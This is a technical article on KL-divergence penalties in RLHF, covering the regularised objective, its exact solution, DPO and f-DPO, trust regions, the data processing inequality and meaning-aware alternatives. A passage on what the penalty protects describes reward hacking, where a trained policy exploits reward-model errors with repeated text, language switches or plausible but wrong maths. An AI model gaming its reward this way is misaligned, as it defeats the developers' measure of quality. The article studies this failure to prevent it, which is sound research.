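# KL regularisation against a reference policy in RLHF, and the divergences proposed to account for similarity of meaning

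## Reward maximisation with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a text, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Taken far enough, this second step produces text that scores well but reads badly, so most developers add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from an earlier version of itself. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same text. It does not measure differences in meaning. If the probabilities are the same, a model that switches from "happy" to "glad" has drifted as far as one that switches from "happy" to "sad". Researchers have proposed other penalties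 that account for similarity of meaning, and the argument for them depends on how the KL penalty affects training.

### Tokens, prefixes and embeddings

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model takes the prefix (the prompt and every token generated so far) as input and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its own prefix, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

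The model also represents each token as an embedding, a long vector of numbers that it uses in its computations. Training tends to place tokens that occur in similar contexts near one another, so "glad" usually ends up closer to "happy" than to "copper". A vector that represents a whole text is also called an embedding. The KL penalty is calculated only from the output probabilities, not from embeddings.

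### Three stages and one objective

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) takes the three-stage training of OpenAI's InstructGPT as its template. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate about ten thousand examples of instructions with good answers. In the second, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt (33,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the difference between their rewards passed through σ, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. In the third stage, the language model answers more prompts (another 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning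 algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the thing in training, the policy: a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model and the actions are tokens. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. With x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference, the third stage looks for the policy that maximises

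average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. A large β holds the policy close to the reference. The KL divergence for a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses. In words: take the ratio of the two probabilities for each response, take its logarithm, and average under the policy. The result is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

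Take a prompt to which "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.8 and 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.47 for "yes" and −0.92 for "no", and the average, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.19. If the two models swap roles the answer changes to 0.22, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often use the word. The version in the objective, with the average under the policy, goes by the name of reverse KL. It charges heavily when the policy puts real probability on something the reference considered very unlikely. (KL is one of a family, the f-divergences, whose members weight the same ratios differently.)

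### What the penalty protects

A reward model is a fitted approximation, so it has errors. An optimiser that searches for high scores will find those errors, and the result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it stood for. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches an extremely wrong answer. He also reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split a set of preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model. The scores from both models rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

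The penalty counters this by keeping the policy's outputs among those the reference model would plausibly produce. The reward model was trained on roughly such texts, so its scores are more reliable on them. The penalty also keeps the outputs fluent, because the reference model's own text is fluent.

The model's existing abilities are also worth protecting. Lambert summarises work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on new tasks by several methods and measured how much they forgot of their old ones. KL from the starting model, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicted the forgetting closely (R² of 0.96). This is a correlation across training runs, so it does not show that adding a KL penalty would remove the forgetting in any one of them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a KL penalty, but performance still fell on public language benchmarks, and OpenAI mixed ordinary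 pretraining text into the objective to restore it.

### The penalty inside a training run

The sum over all possible responses has too many terms to compute, but it is an average under the policy, so the trainer can estimate it from the responses that the policy already generates during training. Both models compute the probability of each token in a finished response. For each token, the trainer subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's, multiplies the difference by β, and subtracts the result from the reward as a penalty. In the example above with β at 0.1, a sampled "yes" lowers the reward by 0.047, while a sampled "no" raises it by 0.092 because the policy gives "no" a lower probability than the reference does. The penalty for a single token can therefore be negative, though the average under the policy cannot.

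An optimisation algorithm then maximises the net reward. The classic choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of tokens in responses that did better than expected and lowers it for the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does much the same, but it estimates the expected reward from a group of responses to the same prompt, so it needs no separate model to predict it. Lambert notes that GRPO usually puts the KL term directly in the loss, whereas PPO implementations subtract it from the reward.

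The KL divergence can be estimated from sampled tokens in more than one way. If u is the policy's probability of a sampled token divided by the reference's, the plain estimate is log u. A steadier alternative, 1/u − 1 + log u, has the same average and is never negative. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that GRPO and many other methods use this alternative, and that its gradient is biased even though its value is not. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its open-weight model, traces unstable training to this bias. When the policy gives a sampled token a far lower probability than the reference does, 1/u becomes very large, and so does the gradient that raises the token's probability. To correct this, DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the slightly older policy that generated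 the text.

### The policy the objective leads to

The objective has an exact solution. Divide it by −β, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). These products do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, Z(x). What remains to be minimised is the KL divergence between the policy and this rescaled reference, plus a constant, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments are equal. Hence the best policy is

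π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The usual description is that the reward tilts the reference exponentially. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. With β at 1 the products are 0.8 × 2.72 = 2.17 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, and dividing by their total gives 0.60 and 0.40. Other values of β give quite different policies:

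| β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

At β = 1, the tilted policy has a higher net reward than either extreme. Its average reward is 1.40 and its penalty is 0.11, for a net of 1.30 (calculated before rounding). A policy that stays with the reference has an average reward of 1.2 and no penalty. One that always answers B has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, for a net of 0.39.

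Under this formula, the best policy assigns zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference, whatever its reward. If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is also the same as under the reference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of its best policy. The reward r(x, y) equals β · log(π*/π_ref) plus β · log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x), but the second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards. The probability of a human preference can then be written in terms of the policy and the reference. Developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons by raising the log-ratio of the chosen answer above that of the rejected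 one, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The loss still contains the reference and β. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that one fixed β for every pair of answers is too rigid, and they adjust it for each pair.

### A fixed reference and a moving one

PPO also has its own limit on how far the policy moves, which is easy to confuse with the penalty. The algorithm typically generates a batch of responses and then updates the policy several times on that batch. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the batch, and large steps based on that data are unreliable. PPO therefore compares the two policies. Once the ratio of their probabilities for a token leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, moving further in that direction no longer improves the objective.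 The region in which updates are considered safe is called a trust region. It moves during training because each new batch comes from the updated policy, so a run can stay within its trust region at every step and still end up very far from where it began. The penalty is meant to prevent this by measuring distance from a fixed reference.

Much recent work on divergences in language model training concerns the trust region. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100 but hardly alters the distribution. One whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the usual band, though almost a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. They replace the band with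 a smooth penalty on the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. They measure change from the policy that generated the data, so their results do not settle how best to measure distance from a fixed reference.

The terminology obscures the difference between limiting each update and penalising distance from the reference. Lee and colleagues describe the reference penalty as a trust region centred on the reference, with the hard limit replaced by a penalty. This is mathematically correct, and many training runs use both restraints in one formula. DeepSeek-V3.2's objective, for instance, has a clipped ratio against the old policy and a separate KL term against the reference. How much each term restrains the policy depends on the set-up. Lambert points out that many runs take a single update per batch, in which case the clipping never takes effect and only the KL penalty restrains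 the policy. Other runs take up to sixteen updates per batch.

### Who still uses the penalty

Lambert's September 2026 edition describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation and part of most RLHF implementations. That holds where the reward comes from a model of human preference. Practice varies for reasoning models, where the reward often comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Lambert names several reasoning projects that dropped the penalty, including Mistral's Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. He says they did so because such a reward is harder to exploit and because training runs have become much longer, so developers want the policy to be free to explore.

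DeepSeek kept the KL term in the objective for V3.2, but reports that different domains call for different strengths and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. Most published evidence of this kind comes from companies that release their models' weights. The makers of the most complex systems have not disclosed their full training methods, so outsiders can't say with confidence what they do.

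The formula for the best policy shows why reasoning runs are sensitive to β. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference solves some hard problem once in a million attempts. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the penalty solves it about 2% of the time. With β at 0.05, it solves it more than 99% of the time. *CARE-RFT* (2026) describes a related problem with the training signal. The penalty on a token grows without limit as the reference's probability for it approaches zero, and can outweigh the reward just where new strategies might appear. In its experiments, models trained without the penalty improved more on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but models trained with it kept their calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) and their factual reliability.

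One can also give a policy more room by keeping β and periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with a fixed β and with one that shrinks during training. The shrinking β clearly outperformed the fixed one, and the resets outperformed both. The paper explains that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, while a weaker penalty only lets it move further from the reference.

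## Why KL compares only the same token after the same prefix

The KL formula compares the policy's probability for a token only with the reference's probability for the same token after the same prefix. It therefore treats two paraphrases as unrelated outcomes, just as it does a correct answer and a wrong one. Developers can change β or reset the reference, but this changes only the penalty for a given departure from the reference, not what counts as a departure.

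### The same token

Suppose a user uploads a picture of a small cat and asks what is in it, and only four tokens can come next. The reference policy gives most of the probability to "cat". Policy A has shifted that probability to "kitten", and policy B has shifted it to "table".

| Token | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| kitten | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
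| dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| table | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

For a single next token, the sum in the KL formula runs over the vocabulary instead of over whole responses:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log [ p(i) / q(i) ]

Here p(i) is the policy's probability for token i and q(i) is the reference's. For policy A, "dog" and "table" contribute nothing, since both models give each of them 0.05 and ln 1 = 0. "Kitten" contributes 0.85 × ln 17 = 2.41, and "cat" contributes 0.05 × ln(1/17) = −0.14. The total is 2.27 nats, the unit of KL under natural logarithms. Policy B has the same four terms with "kitten" and "table" exchanged, so its KL is also 2.27 nats.

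The person who asked the question would hardly notice the change to policy A but would think policy B was broken. The formula doesn't account for that difference, because the only term containing p(kitten) compares it with q(kitten), not q(cat).

The four-word illustration comes from *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes KL as comparing probabilities only "at identical indices", where an index is a token's position in the vocabulary list. In its own figure, the distributions have mismatched support (some tokens have zero probability under one model but not the other), and the KL values are infinite. It adds that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL that stays finite because it compares both distributions with their average, still gives the two policies the same distance from the reference.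 A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a trainer should rarely meet an infinite KL value. But two policies can get the same distance even when no probability is zero, as the table shows.

The penalty is also equal during training. When policy A generates "kitten", the trainer deducts β × ln 17 from the reward, or 0.28 if β is 0.1. The deduction is the same when policy B generates "table". The two words are also equal in the formula for the optimal policy. Policy A has raised the odds of "kitten" against "cat" from 1:17 to 17:1, a factor of 289. For that to be optimal at this β, the reward for "kitten" must exceed the reward for "cat" by β × ln 289, or 0.57. "Table" needs the same advantage to reach the same odds. A good reward model would never give "table" that advantage, so the reward would distinguish the near-synonym from the error. But developers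 add the penalty for cases in which the reward model is wrong, and the penalty does not distinguish the two words in those cases.

Tokens can be even closer in meaning than "cat" and "kitten" and still count as separate outcomes. Many vocabularies list "cat", "Cat" and "cat" with a leading space as three different tokens. A model can often produce the same word either as one token or as two shorter tokens, and KL over token sequences treats these as two outcomes even though the reader sees the same word.

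Na and colleagues also examined a real answer, in which a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2B named the largest fairs in Massachusetts. At the word "fairs", the policy had moved probability between words of similar meaning, and the KL penalty was large. They chose this answer to illustrate their argument, so it is evidence that the problem occurs in real models, but not of how often it occurs.

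### The same prefix

Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of a response, and so do log-ratios. Averaging their sum under the policy gives the chain rule for KL:

KL over responses = Σₙ average over prefixes of KL( π(·|prefix) ‖ π_ref(·|prefix) )

Here n is the position of the token, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. The policy generates the prefixes. Both models predict the next token from the same prefix, even when the reference would almost never have generated that prefix.

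Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) build an estimator on this identity in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. At every prefix in a sampled response, they compute the next-token KL exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary, then add up the results. They prove that this estimator has the same average as one that uses only the log-ratios of the sampled tokens, and that its variance is never higher. In experiments with GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, it gave the steadiest estimates of the methods compared. The popular estimator 1/u − 1 + log u sometimes had unbounded variance.

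The penalty would miss similarity of meaning even if the trainer looked beyond the one token sampled at each step. The estimator of Amini and colleagues uses every probability that the two models compute, including those for "cat" and "kitten", and it would still return 2.27 for both policies in the example.

Because KL compares tokens only after the same prefix, it does not account for two responses having the same words in a different order. Suppose the only possible answers to a question about popular pets are "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". The reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy reverses these. The KL at the first token is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats. The remaining tokens add nothing, because both models always continue "cats" with "and dogs" and "dogs" with "and cats". The total would still be 1.76 nats if the second answer were "rocks and sand". The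 word "dogs" starts one answer and ends the other, so its two occurrences have different prefixes and no term of the sum compares them.

Since both models continue from the policy's text, the KL penalty for a new wording also depends on how the reference continues once that wording has begun. Suppose a reference uses British spelling in 5% of its responses and a policy uses it in 95%. If each response keeps to one spelling throughout, the first word with two spellings adds 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65 nats. Later ones add nothing, because after "colour" both models are certain to write "favour". If both models instead choose a spelling independently at each such word, with the same probabilities, the penalty for a response with ten such words is 26.5 nats, ten times as much for the same meaning. Real models probably fall between these cases, since they tend to continue a text in the style in which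 it began.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" are similar in meaning but may be far apart under token-level divergences, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ in meaning but may be close. KL fits only the first part of this description. Because KL compares distributions rather than sentences, applying the example means imagining a reference that usually answers "Hi there" and a policy that has moved to one of the alternatives. If the reference gave both alternatives the same small probability, KL is the same whichever one the policy moved to. The shared word "there" doesn't lower KL for "Hit there", because it follows a different prefix. "Hit there" is closer to "Hi there" by the number of changed tokens, but that is a different measure.

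### Relabelling the vocabulary

The tie between policies A and B is an instance of a general fact, which is that relabelling the tokens never changes the KL divergence. Let σ be any rearrangement of the vocabulary, so that token i gets the new label σ(i). Let p′ and q′ be the relabelled distributions, with p′(σ(i)) = p(i) and q′(σ(i)) = q(i). Then

KL(p′ ‖ q′) = Σⱼ p′(j) · log [ p′(j) / q′(j) ] = Σᵢ p(i) · log [ p(i) / q(i) ] = KL(p ‖ q)

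The middle step holds because each j equals σ(i) for exactly one i. The two sums contain the same terms in a different order.

Swapping the labels "kitten" and "table" turns policy A into policy B. It doesn't change the reference, which gives both tokens a probability of 0.05. The two KL divergences must therefore be equal.

The same argument shows that KL cannot take account of distances between tokens. Suppose "cat" is at distance 1 from "kitten" and at distance 10 from "table". A measure that uses these distances to rank policy A closer to the reference than policy B must give a different result when the token labels change but the distances stay fixed. KL never does, so it cannot be such a measure. The Wasserstein distance does use the distances, because it weights the probability moved from one token to another by how far apart the two tokens are.

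For whole responses, σ can be any one-to-one mapping between texts. If the outputs of both models went through the same cipher, which replaced every possible response with a different one, the KL divergence between the models would not change.

Mathematicians built this invariance in on purpose. *Information Geometry Connecting Wasserstein Distance and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2017) describes it as the principle behind one geometry of probability distributions, which must stay the same under every reversible transformation of the random variables. The paper compares this with the geometry of transport, where the Wasserstein distance between two distributions depends on how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other. *When Optimal Transport Meets Information Geometry* (2022) notes that on some curved spaces, rearranging the outcomes can make the Wasserstein distance as small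 as one likes. Any such rearrangement leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

### The data processing inequality

The invariance follows from a stronger property. Suppose that a program edits the outputs of two models by merging, deleting or randomly replacing words, and that it applies the same rules whichever model wrote the text. According to the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the edited outputs cannot be greater than the divergence between the originals. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, state the general condition. If a transformation, which may be random, turns an outcome X into an outcome Y, a divergence D satisfies the inequality when

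D(P_X ; Q_X) ≥ D(P_Y ; Q_Y)

for every transformation and every pair of distributions P and Q.

This makes sense if the purpose is to tell two models apart. An observer trying to work out which model wrote a response can use any difference in wording as a clue, and editing the response can only remove clues. For this observer, "kitten" is as good a sign of policy A as "table" is of policy B, because each word is seventeen times as likely under its policy as under the reference.

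In the four-token example, suppose that the program replaces "kitten" with "cat" in a fixed share of cases:

| Share of "kitten" replaced | KL of policy A from the reference | KL of policy B from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Half | 0.91 | 2.22 |
| All | 0 | 2.19 |

The divergence never rises in either column. Policy A's vanishes once nobody can distinguish the two words, and policy B's hardly changes. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), which applies such divergences to rewarding people for honest reports, includes a proof that the divergence falls if and only if the processing can send two outcomes with different probability ratios to the same result. For policy A the ratios are 1/17 for "cat" and 17 for "kitten", so mixing the two words removes a lot of the divergence. For policy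 B they are 1/17 and 1, and mixing removes little because policy B rarely uses either word.

Any divergence that satisfies the data-processing inequality is invariant under relabelling, because relabelling is a reversible form of processing. The divergence cannot rise when the labels change or when they change back, so it must stay the same.

A penalty that accounts for meaning should rank policy A closer to the reference than policy B, but no divergence that satisfies the inequality in full can do so. Exchanging "kitten" and "table" turns A into B and leaves the reference unchanged, so a measure that ranked A closer would rise under the exchange and violate the inequality. A measure can still satisfy the inequality for some transformations. The Wasserstein distance, for example, cannot rise under a transformation that never moves two outcomes further apart.

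### Which divergences satisfy it

KL shares the property with a whole family. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q(i) · f( p(i) / q(i) )

where f is a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight) and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL. The Hungarian mathematician Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, surveys these measures, which he and, independently, Ali and Silvey had introduced decades earlier.

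The proof that merging two tokens never raises an f-divergence takes a few lines. Let tokens 1 and 2 have reference probabilities q₁ and q₂ and probability ratios u₁ and u₂. The merged token has the reference probability q₁ + q₂, and its ratio is the average of u₁ and u₂ with weights proportional to q₁ and q₂. A convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function's values, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

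(q₁ + q₂) · f(merged ratio) ≤ q₁ · f(u₁) + q₂ · f(u₂)

The left side is what the merged token contributes to the divergence, and the right side is what the two tokens contributed separately.

A converse theorem applies to decomposable divergences, which are sums of the form Σ δ(p(i), q(i)) over outcomes i, with the same function δ for every outcome. If there are at least three outcomes, any decomposable divergence that satisfies the data processing inequality must be an f-divergence.

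Amari (2009), in *α-Divergence Is Unique, Belonging to Both f-Divergence and Bregman Divergence Classes*, gives a short proof. Suppose that two tokens have the same probability ratio u. Which of the two appeared is then no clue to the model that wrote it, so merging them must leave the divergence unchanged:

δ(u·q₁, q₁) + δ(u·q₂, q₂) = δ(u·(q₁ + q₂), q₁ + q₂)

For a fixed u, the function δ(u·q, q) is thus additive in q. Apart from pathological exceptions, an additive function of q is a constant times q. The constant can depend on u, so we call it f(u). Each term of the divergence is then q · f(p/q), as in the definition.

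The theorem requires at least three outcomes. Jiao and colleagues found that it is false for two, and that earlier published proofs fail in that case. For the distributions (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q), the measure 4(p − q)² is decomposable and satisfies the inequality, but it isn't an f-divergence. With two outcomes, q₁ + q₂ is always 1, so the additive equation holds for too few cases to determine the form of δ. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so this exception doesn't affect next-token penalties.

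Decomposability is a strong assumption because it allows p(i) to be compared only with q(i), but dropping it while keeping the data processing inequality doesn't let a divergence account for similarity. The square of an f-divergence and the larger of two f-divergences both satisfy the inequality, though in general neither is decomposable. Amari conjectured that every divergence that never increases when outcomes are merged is a function of a single f-divergence. Jiao and colleagues credit Polyanskiy and Verdú with observing that a divergence can satisfy the inequality without being an f-divergence. All these measures are invariant under relabelling, so they give policies A and B the same distance from the reference.

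### Changes of meaning and changes of wording

Replacing every text with its meaning is a form of processing too, so the KL divergence over texts is at least as large as the divergence over meanings. For KL, one can calculate the difference exactly. Sort all possible texts into classes, with every text in exactly one class and all texts in a class alike in meaning. If text y belongs to class c, its probability is that of the class times that of y within the class:

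p(y) = p(c) · p(y|c)

The reference probability q(y) factors in the same way. The log-ratio for y is then the log-ratio for its class plus the log-ratio for y within the class. Averaging both parts under the policy gives

KL over texts = KL over classes + Σ p(c) · KL( p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c) )

where the sum runs over classes. The algebra is the same as in the chain rule, with the class in the place of the prefix and the wording in the place of the next token.

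If "cat" and "kitten" form one class and "dog" and "table" each form their own, the reference gives the three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Policy A gives the classes the same probabilities, so its KL over classes is zero and all 2.27 nats come from the shift between "cat" and "kitten". Policy B gives the classes probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, so its KL over classes is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.90) + 0.85 × ln 17, or 2.19 nats. The remaining 0.08 nats come from within the cat-and-kitten class, where the odds between the two words change from 17:1 to even.

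The split depends on how finely one divides the texts:

| Classes | Policy A: between + within | Policy B: between + within |
|---|---|---|
| Every token separate | 2.27 + 0 | 2.27 + 0 |
| Cat and kitten together | 0 + 2.27 | 2.19 + 0.08 |
| Cat, kitten and dog together | 0 + 2.27 | 2.13 + 0.14 |
| All tokens together | 0 + 2.27 | 0 + 2.27 |

The total is 2.27 in every row. The ordinary KL penalty corresponds to the first row, where each text has its own class, so every change of wording counts as a change of meaning.

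Not every f-divergence splits in this way. Csiszár calls the version for two merged outcomes recursivity, and he reports a theorem by Kannappan and Ng that any divergence with this property is a constant multiple of KL if it also doesn't depend on the order of three outcomes, is reasonably regular, and is zero for two identical fair coins. The related divergences "of degree α" weight the within-class term by p(c)^α · q(c)^(1−α), which involves both models, whereas KL weights it by the policy's probability alone. Policy B's within-class term is therefore small, even though the wording has changed a good deal inside the cat-and-kitten class, because policy B gives that class a probability of only 0.10.

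Since the within-class term is never negative, KL over texts is always at least as large as KL over meanings. If a trainer keeps the divergence over texts below 2 nats, the divergence over meanings is also below 2 nats. This holds for any way of sorting texts into classes, even if the trainer doesn't know the classes. However, KL over texts overstates the change in meaning by the within-class term, and the size of that term can't be worked out from the total alone. In the spelling example, all 26.5 nats could be overstatement. Penalising only the between-class term would avoid this, but it requires a program that can sort texts by meaning, and any sorting mistakes would cause errors in the penalty.

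The division into classes is also cruder than similarity of meaning. Whether two texts belong in the same class depends on the question. If the user had asked how old the animal was, "kitten" would be a different answer from "cat", and policy A's 2.27 nats would measure a real change in meaning. Similarity comes in degrees, too. "Warm" is close to "hot" and "hot" is close to "scorching", but few people would put "warm" and "scorching" in one class, so any boundary separates some near-synonyms.

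KL over classes has the same limitation as KL over tokens, because the formula compares each class only with itself. Suppose a third policy shifts its preference from "cat" to "dog", giving "dog" a probability of 0.85 and the other three tokens 0.05 each. With "cat" and "kitten" in one class, its KL over classes is 2.19 nats, the same as for the policy that answers "table", even though a dog, like a cat, is an animal.

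## Other f-divergences change the weighting but not the pairing

Every f-divergence adds up q(i) · f(u) over the tokens, where q(i) is the reference's probability for token i and u is the policy's probability for that token divided by q(i). Changing f changes the penalty for a given ratio, but each token is still compared only with itself. Several groups have still replaced KL with other f-divergences, because the weighting affects how varied a model's answers are and how far it can exploit a faulty reward.

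### Six choices of f

The functions below follow the list for language model training in *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The third column gives the derivative f′, which matters more in practice than f. The last column gives the divergence from the reference. It is the same for policy A, which prefers "kitten" to "cat", and policy B, which prefers "table".

| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | Value for A and for B |
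|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | 2.27 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 2.27 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.86 |
| α-divergence (0 < α < 1) | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | 1.95 at α = 0.5 |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(u − 1) | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | 0.80 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | 13.55 |

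The values for A and B agree because both policies have the same ratios with the same reference probabilities attached. (Forward and reverse KL agree with each other here only because policy A exchanges two of the reference's probabilities.)

The divergences differ in which departures from the reference they penalise. Suppose a reference opens its answers in two ways, each half the time, and the policy shifts these probabilities to 0.999 and 0.001. Reverse KL is then 0.69 nats, and it can never exceed log 2, however rare the second opening becomes. Forward KL, which averages under the reference, is 2.76 nats and grows without limit as that opening becomes rarer. Forward KL therefore penalises a policy for abandoning anything the reference does, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for doing things the reference rarely does.

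Chi-squared penalises large increases in a token's probability much more heavily than reverse KL does. In the table, 12.80 of the 13.55 comes from the one token that became seventeen times more likely. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, here 80%, regardless of ratios. Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences have upper limits (1.39 for Jensen–Shannon in the form above, 4 for α = 0.5), so they barely restrain a policy that has already moved most of its probability elsewhere.

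### Two complaints about reverse KL

Reverse KL is often called mode-seeking, because a policy that can't match every part of the reference does better by fitting one part well than by spreading over all of them. Wang and colleagues blame this tendency for the loss of variety after RLHF. They cite studies in which fine-tuned models gave repetitive answers or expressed a narrow range of political views.

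Reverse KL's mode-seeking tendency explains less than its name suggests. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, so reverse KL doesn't by itself remove one of two equally good answers. The exact solution narrows because a small β strengthens the exponential tilt toward high-reward responses. Training that stops short of the exact solution can narrow the policy further.

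The other complaint is over-optimisation, another name for reward hacking. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to prevent it when the comparisons were collected in advance and cover only some of the possible answers. Protection from a faulty reward requires a heavy penalty when the model makes a rare answer more likely. This is the opposite of the remedy for too little variety, which is a heavy penalty for dropping an answer.

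### f-DPO

The loss in DPO contains log u because its derivation assumes a reverse KL penalty. Wang and colleagues repeated the derivation for a general f and called the result f-DPO. The task is to maximise the average reward minus β times the f-divergence, with probabilities that sum to one and are never negative. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x, y) − β · f′(u) − λ(x) + μ(y) = 0

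Here λ(x) is constant for each prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. The term μ(y) keeps them non-negative, and it is zero for every response with positive probability.

The method requires μ(y) to be zero for every response, since otherwise it would not cancel when the loss compares two responses. This holds if f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. As a response's probability approaches zero, the reduction in penalty per unit of probability added then grows without limit, so the best policy gives every response some probability. Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences all meet this condition. Chi-squared and total variation don't, because their derivatives at zero are finite (−2 and −½), so the best policy gives zero probability to a response whose reward is low enough.

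Where the condition holds, the reward is β · f′(u) plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred response with ratio u₁ and a rejected one with ratio u₂, the loss is

−log σ( β · f′(u₁) − β · f′(u₂) )

With reverse KL this is ordinary DPO. With forward KL, β · log u becomes −β/u.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They sampled 25 answers to each test prompt and measured their variety with self-BLEU, the overlap in wording among the answers, and distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

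| Divergence | Accuracy on preferences (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

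Forward KL gives the most varied answers, but its accuracy is close to chance (50%). Compared with reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon loses almost no accuracy and adds almost no variety. Jensen–Shannon beat reverse KL on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions judged by GPT-4, so the ranking depends on how quality is measured.

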